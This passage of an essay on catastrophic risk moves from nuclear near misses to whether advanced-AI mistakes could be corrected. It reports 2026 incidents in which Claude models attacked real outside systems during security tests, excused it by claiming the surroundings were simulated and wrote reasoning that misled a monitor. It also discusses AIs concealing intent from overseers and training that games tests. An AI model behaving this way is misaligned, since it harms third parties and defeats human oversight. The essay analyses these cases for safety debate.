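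According to an account in The Spectator, the danger came after the submarine had surfaced. An American plane dropped flares to light its photographs, and Captain Valentin Savitsky, thinking this was an attack, hurried below and ordered his crew to ready the torpedoes. A signal officer trying to follow him got stuck in the hatch with his searchlight. During the delay, Arkhipov saw the Americans signal an apology and cancelled the order. Arkhipov's judgement matters in both accounts, but in this one the outcome also depended on the signal officer getting stuck.

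On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more, according to Physics Today. Three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the United States was openly planning to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov suspected a fault and reported the warnings as a false alarm. He was right, as an unusual alignment of sunlight on high clouds had triggered the satellites.

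Miles cited both men's cases to Shapira as times when "it could very easily have gone the other way". He granted that people who thought nuclear war was certain were wrong. But he thinks those who considered the risk unacceptably high were absolutely right, and that humanity dealt with the problem "only just". On this view, humanity came close to failing during the Cold War, and people who take comfort from that history have misread it.

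Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort*, which draws on declassified documents and interviews, judges that the world has been lucky and that individuals several times prevented the use of nuclear weapons, often by disobeying protocol. Former US secretary of state Dean Acheson credited "plain dumb luck" for the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis.

Others think these stories are exaggerated. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, points out in History that Petrov could neither approve nor stop a retaliatory launch. False alarms were fairly common, and officers had procedures for checking them. Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary command that only made it possible to transmit a launch order. They would have decided to fire only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig still admires what Petrov did.

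Chatham House takes the middle position that Petrov's report calmed a situation that could have led to the preliminary command. That seems fair, because other people would probably have caught the mistake, but they would have had only minutes to do so, during one of the tensest months of the Cold War.

The French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, argued more broadly against crediting luck for the absence of nuclear war. He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful. In his judgement, none of these events came very close to nuclear war. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, similarly wrote that there had arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

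The seriousness of even that crisis is debatable. President Kennedy put the chance of war at "between one in three and even". Andrew Stigler (2016) quotes this figure in *The Danger of False Peril* before asking how serious the threat really was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used Kennedy's estimate in a rough comparison with natural risks. If only 0.1% of nuclear wars caused extinction, his lower figure would still imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their most cautious limit on the annual risk from nature. If Kennedy overestimated the chance of war tenfold, the risk would fall below that limit, so the comparison depends heavily on his estimate.

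### What near misses add

The anthropic shadow matters much less for nuclear war than for extinction, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could look back on it. If 0.1% of nuclear wars killed everyone, *Q* would be 99.9%. With *P* at 50%, Ćirković's formula then gives an underestimate of only about 0.05%. On some views, a war that left far fewer people would still bias the sample somewhat.

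The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore evidence about how likely nuclear war is. As the table shows, an annual risk of 5% would have given the world only about a 2% chance of 80 years without nuclear war, so 5% is probably too high. A risk of 1% would have given it a 45% chance, so the record is consistent with that risk. Yet at 1% a year, a nuclear war in the next 80 years is more likely than not. The selection effect could be very strong for superintelligence, which might leave no survivors, but there is no record for it to distort because nobody has faced that danger yet.

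People can also study near misses, events that could have become catastrophes but did not. They can do this whether or not the anthropic shadow is real, because near misses leave witnesses and documents. These can show why a catastrophe didn't happen, which a count of safe years leaves out. Two countries could each go 80 years without a nuclear accident, one because its safeguards worked and the other through luck, such as somebody getting stuck in a hatch.

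A list of near misses can support either side. Suppose there were 12, each with an independent 50% chance of ending in nuclear use. The chance of escaping all 12 would be about 1 in 4,000, so the fact that none ended that way suggests that the typical risk was much lower, which supports Tertrais. But if each had a 5% chance, the world would have escaped all 12 about 54% of the time. Each incident may not have looked like the brink of war, yet together they would have carried a 46% chance of at least one nuclear weapon being used.

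The survival record cannot show whether the right figure was 5% or 0.1%. To find out, investigators have to work out what else would have had to go wrong, as Podvig did for Petrov's alarm. They also have to find the incidents, and governments keep many of the records secret.

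## Whether mistakes with advanced AI could be corrected

People survived nuclear near misses and could study them to improve the safeguards. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that nobody can manage existential risks by trial and error, the method Wildavsky favoured, because there is no opportunity to learn from the first error. People would have to foresee a danger they had never experienced and pay to prevent it without the disaster that usually persuades them to do so.

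In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one so far to luck, because people have not been careful about what they draw. They also cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

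His main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could build. Real ones need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only states have managed it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made a bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Any angry person could then have destroyed a city, and governments would have had to control materials as common as glass. Humanity was lucky that nuclear bombs are hard to build, just as it was lucky in Crutzen's example of bromine.

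The urn shows that a black ball is conceivable, but it doesn't show that AI is one. The easy bomb also differs from the danger Miles describes. Everyone would understand the problem after the first city was destroyed, and the difficulty would be stopping the next attacker. With superintelligence, the worry is that a single failure by a well-meaning developer could be irreversible.

### The first critical try

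Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of that worry in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* in June 2022. He wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time an AI system is powerful enough that nobody could undo a failure. He thought the problem could be solved, and that a textbook from a century in the future might contain fairly simple methods for doing so. But researchers normally find such methods by failing repeatedly, and here they cannot safely test the system they most need to understand. Some of its problems may never appear in weaker systems. For example, an AI that wanted to be rid of its overseers would have no reason to show it while they could still switch it off.

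In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before an AI could kill everyone from the time after. Methods developed before that point have to work after it. The book compares this problem to that of space probes, which engineers can test at length on the ground but cannot retrieve after launch. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, and nobody could go and repair it, though NASA could use what it learned on later missions. However, engineers often fix distant probes by radio, and developers could likewise fix a powerful AI if it still accepted their corrections.

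Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that there would be a first critical try, but disagreed that researchers could learn little from failures before it. He argued that they can produce small examples of misalignment on purpose, test whether they understand what goes on inside a model, and use weaker AI to help with the research. But nothing forces them to finish, because a company can leave alignment unsolved and still have a product that works, whereas a badly designed bridge falls down. Christiano therefore thought that having only one critical try made the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science.

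Clara Collier made a related objection to the book in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review in the magazine Asterisk. She thought the book's case depended on AI jumping suddenly from manageable to overwhelming, and that the book did little to defend this assumption. If abilities grow gradually, developers can study a series of systems, each slightly more capable than the last. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered that even gradual progress includes a first system that could win against humanity.

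Harms is right about that, but gradual progress would still help a good deal. The last safe system would closely resemble the first dangerous one, so most of what developers knew about the safe one should still apply. The exception is a system that behaves well only because it expects to lose if it misbehaves. A small gain in ability could greatly change its behaviour, and earlier tests would have given no warning because it would have passed them as reliably as an aligned system.

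The disagreement is mainly about whether lessons from systems that cannot overpower people apply to systems that can. Nobody can test this directly without risking being overpowered. But researchers can study how well developers notice and understand failures in current systems, and whether training in one situation affects behaviour in another.

### The 2026 incidents

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A fifth incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment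 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that in nine of the 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) called the incident serious but said it caused no real-world harm.

Much of this supports the optimists. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. It added tests for the behaviour and strengthened its monitoring. In its simulation of part of the situation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. People found a fault, studied it and reduced it, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to do with such problems.

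Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August because the first search in its investigation had missed some relevant records. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records.

Anthropic also misread the incidents at first. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have relied on their stated beliefs. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

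One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which looks for reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning was misleading. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the first sign at the UK institute was unusual data leaving its research systems, which the security team noticed. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but that in all of them the models "weren't being monitored".

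In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the UK test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that its surroundings are simulated, because this may be an excuse.

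These failures were correctable mainly because they were small. Anthropic took seven months to find one and several weeks to change its mind about the others, but the delays did little harm. On a first critical try, developers would have to notice and understand the failure while they could still stop the system. The incidents support Christiano's claim that weaker systems reveal problems worth knowing about, but they are poor evidence that developers would respond in time.

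### Does good behaviour carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported more encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving on a very different task, a test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training models directly on cases like those in the test also improved their test scores, but separate audits found no improvement, so a developer who looked only at the test would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

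Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside the company's models. In a December 2026 update on the team's priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some methods may carry over much better than others. But if training on current models often fails to carry over from one situation to another, it would be rash to assume that it will carry over to systems far more capable than today's.

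David Dalrymple, usually known as Davidad, is much more hopeful. He ran Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme on containing AI that nobody could trust. He now puts the chance of doom below 5%, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. The episode's AI-written introduction gives his 2022 estimate as between 70% and 80%.

Davidad had tested each new language model for signs of wisdom since GPT-2 and found none until 2025, when two models began to answer well. He thought most of their successors were better still. He also points to research in which training a model to write insecure code also made it praise Hitler. This suggests to him that good traits are linked to one another inside a model, as are bad ones, so training one virtue should strengthen others, and bad misalignment should be noticeable. He adds that misaligned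 products don't sell.

The host, Nathan Labenz, was less sure. He thought models might soon do months of work at a time, with perhaps a one in 1,000 chance of betraying the user along the way. Davidad accepted this but said people could have AIs work in groups. If each of 20 AIs has a one in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day, he said, a majority will never do so together. He is right if the AIs defect independently, since the chance is then less than one in a billion billion billion. But AIs built by similar methods may fail for the same reasons, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that models from different companies behaved alike. Davidad thinks that varying the instructions and using models from competing companies would provide enough diversity.

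Davidad divides his remaining 5% into five risks of about 1% each: that he is wrong about AI tending towards wisdom, that people lose the competition for land to solar farms, that someone uses AI to make a terrible pathogen, that a country launches a military strike with AI, and that two powerful coalitions go to war. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that biological humans will inevitably lose their power over the next century, and that this is not necessarily bad. Miles's fears include people gradually losing their say, so Davidad's figure leaves out some outcomes that Miles would include.

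Davidad's change of mind is notable because he spent years planning for AI that nobody could trust. But his main evidence is his own impression of the models, which he admits he cannot convey to others. He also said his optimism would not apply to a "sharp left turn", Soares's term for a sudden leap in ability that alignment does not keep up with. His view therefore depends on whether such a leap happens, which is much the same question that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about.

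### What muddling through would consist of

People who expect humanity to survive advanced AI seldom explain how. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sets out four main ways humanity could survive. Technical barriers could stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. Humanity could ban the research. Powerful AI could have goals that give it no reason to destroy people. Or people could reliably detect and disable any AI that did have a reason. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, where "destroyed" includes a drastic, lasting fall in population or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

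A technical barrier to AI progress would require the least effort from people, but it is hard to count on one because a series of recent forecasts underestimated AI. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI need not be superintelligent to be dangerous, since millions of systems with roughly human ability could run much of the economy and control many weapons.

A ban would have to overcome competition between companies and between countries. A warning shot, meaning a limited failure that reveals a danger while there is still time to respond, could lead to one. Cappelen and colleagues mention the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the use of passenger airships. A small AI accident is likely but unlikely to persuade people to support a ban, and one huge enough to persuade them is less likely to leave time to respond. The accident would also have to be clearly caused by AI and not preventable by a small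 change. Cars have not been banned, even though road accidents kill more than a million people a year.

The 2026 incidents were poor warning shots by these standards. They did little damage, and much of the remedy was to isolate the tests from the internet and monitor them more closely. Still, Anthropic cited them as one reason to support a coordinated, verifiable way to pace AI development. Davidad thinks the chance of an agreement to slow down is mostly gone, because alignment is going well enough that each country fears its rivals more than its own AI.

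On alignment, Cappelen and colleagues argue that companies will build AIs to compete on their behalf, that AIs will seek resources and resist control for much the same reasons Miles gives, and that current training methods do not inspire confidence. Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that these points do not show that AI would destroy anyone. Nation-states also pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict, but nobody concludes from this alone that they will end humanity. Power is useful for most goals, but an AI would not necessarily pursue it without limit. A father, for example, needs some money and influence to care for his children but may have good reasons not to seek more.

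Svarc also examines the evidence that current methods fail. In one cited example, a model that was supposed to evaluate a simple expression first asked the user an unnecessary question. Researchers designed many of the examples to go wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often such failures happen in practice.

Svarc's reply succeeds against that evidence. The 2026 incidents are more serious evidence, because the models harmed outsiders in tests that nobody had designed to make them do so. But the models were pursuing the tasks people had set them, and Anthropic saw no sign of a wider bid for power. Svarc also does not try to show that alignment will succeed, and refuting an argument that it will fail would not meet Miles's engineering standard.

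The last way to survive is oversight. Cappelen and colleagues point out that every check depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch. They consider a period of a few thousand years, over which small risks add up. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years. But if the risk started at 0.1% a year and halved every decade, the total risk over all future time would be about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues do not expect the risk to fall so smoothly, because new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone has learned to control them.

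If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

If each of the four safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each has a 10% chance, it is one in 10,000. Disagreements about how reliable each safeguard is therefore lead to much larger disagreements about survival.

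Cappelen and colleagues define each probability as the chance that a safeguard fails given that the earlier ones have failed, so multiplying the probabilities does not assume independence. It would be a mistake to estimate them by judging each safeguard separately, because the safeguards share causes of failure, and the failure of earlier ones makes later failures more likely. Reckless competition, for example, makes a ban less likely and also leaves less time for alignment and oversight. An AI in conflict with people is harder both to align and to control.

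Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. In a careful world each safeguard has a 20% chance of failing, and in a careless one 80%. Each safeguard judged separately then has a 50% chance of failing, as before. But the chance that all four fail is

½ × 0.2⁴ + ½ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 21%,

more than three times the earlier figure. Dependence can also help, for instance if a visible failure of oversight leads to a ban. For that to happen, the failure would have to leave people able to impose one.

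### Could safety measures make the disaster larger?

If small failures can save humanity by frightening people into a ban, preventing them may be dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne develop an extreme version of this argument in "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" They imagine that a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would be wrong to give it to her. They suggest that AI safety measures may resemble the chalk. The measures make things worse if a serious failure is certain, if failures get worse as AI grows more powerful, and if the measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. They present this as a puzzle that anyone working on AI safety should be able to answer, not as advice to stop.

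Cappelen and colleagues argue that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. This is their answer to the objection that failure is not certain, so a good measure might prevent it altogether. They count any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people as a failure. If a measure prevented a disaster that would have killed 10,000 people but left a one in 800,000 chance of one that killed all eight billion, the expected number of deaths would be the same.

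That calculation assumes the smaller disaster would end the danger. The climber with broken bones probably goes home, but AI companies might fix the immediate fault and carry on. If carrying on leads to extinction, it is more useful to compare the chance of extinction with the safety measure to the chance that, without it, people would carry on after the smaller disaster. If that second chance were 70%, a measure that left a 40% risk of extinction would still be much better than none.

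Cappelen and colleagues give an example that weakens their argument. A terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and the only attack anyone can stop is the one on the village. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but that is no reason to let the village be destroyed. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but reply that an early AI disaster might prevent later ones. They also concede they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks only the larger failure would be shocking enough to stop development.

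Their argument applies best to measures that, like the chalk, make a system just reliable enough for people to trust it with more power. It is much weaker against monitoring that exposes failures while they are still small, because people can learn from those failures without suffering serious harm first.
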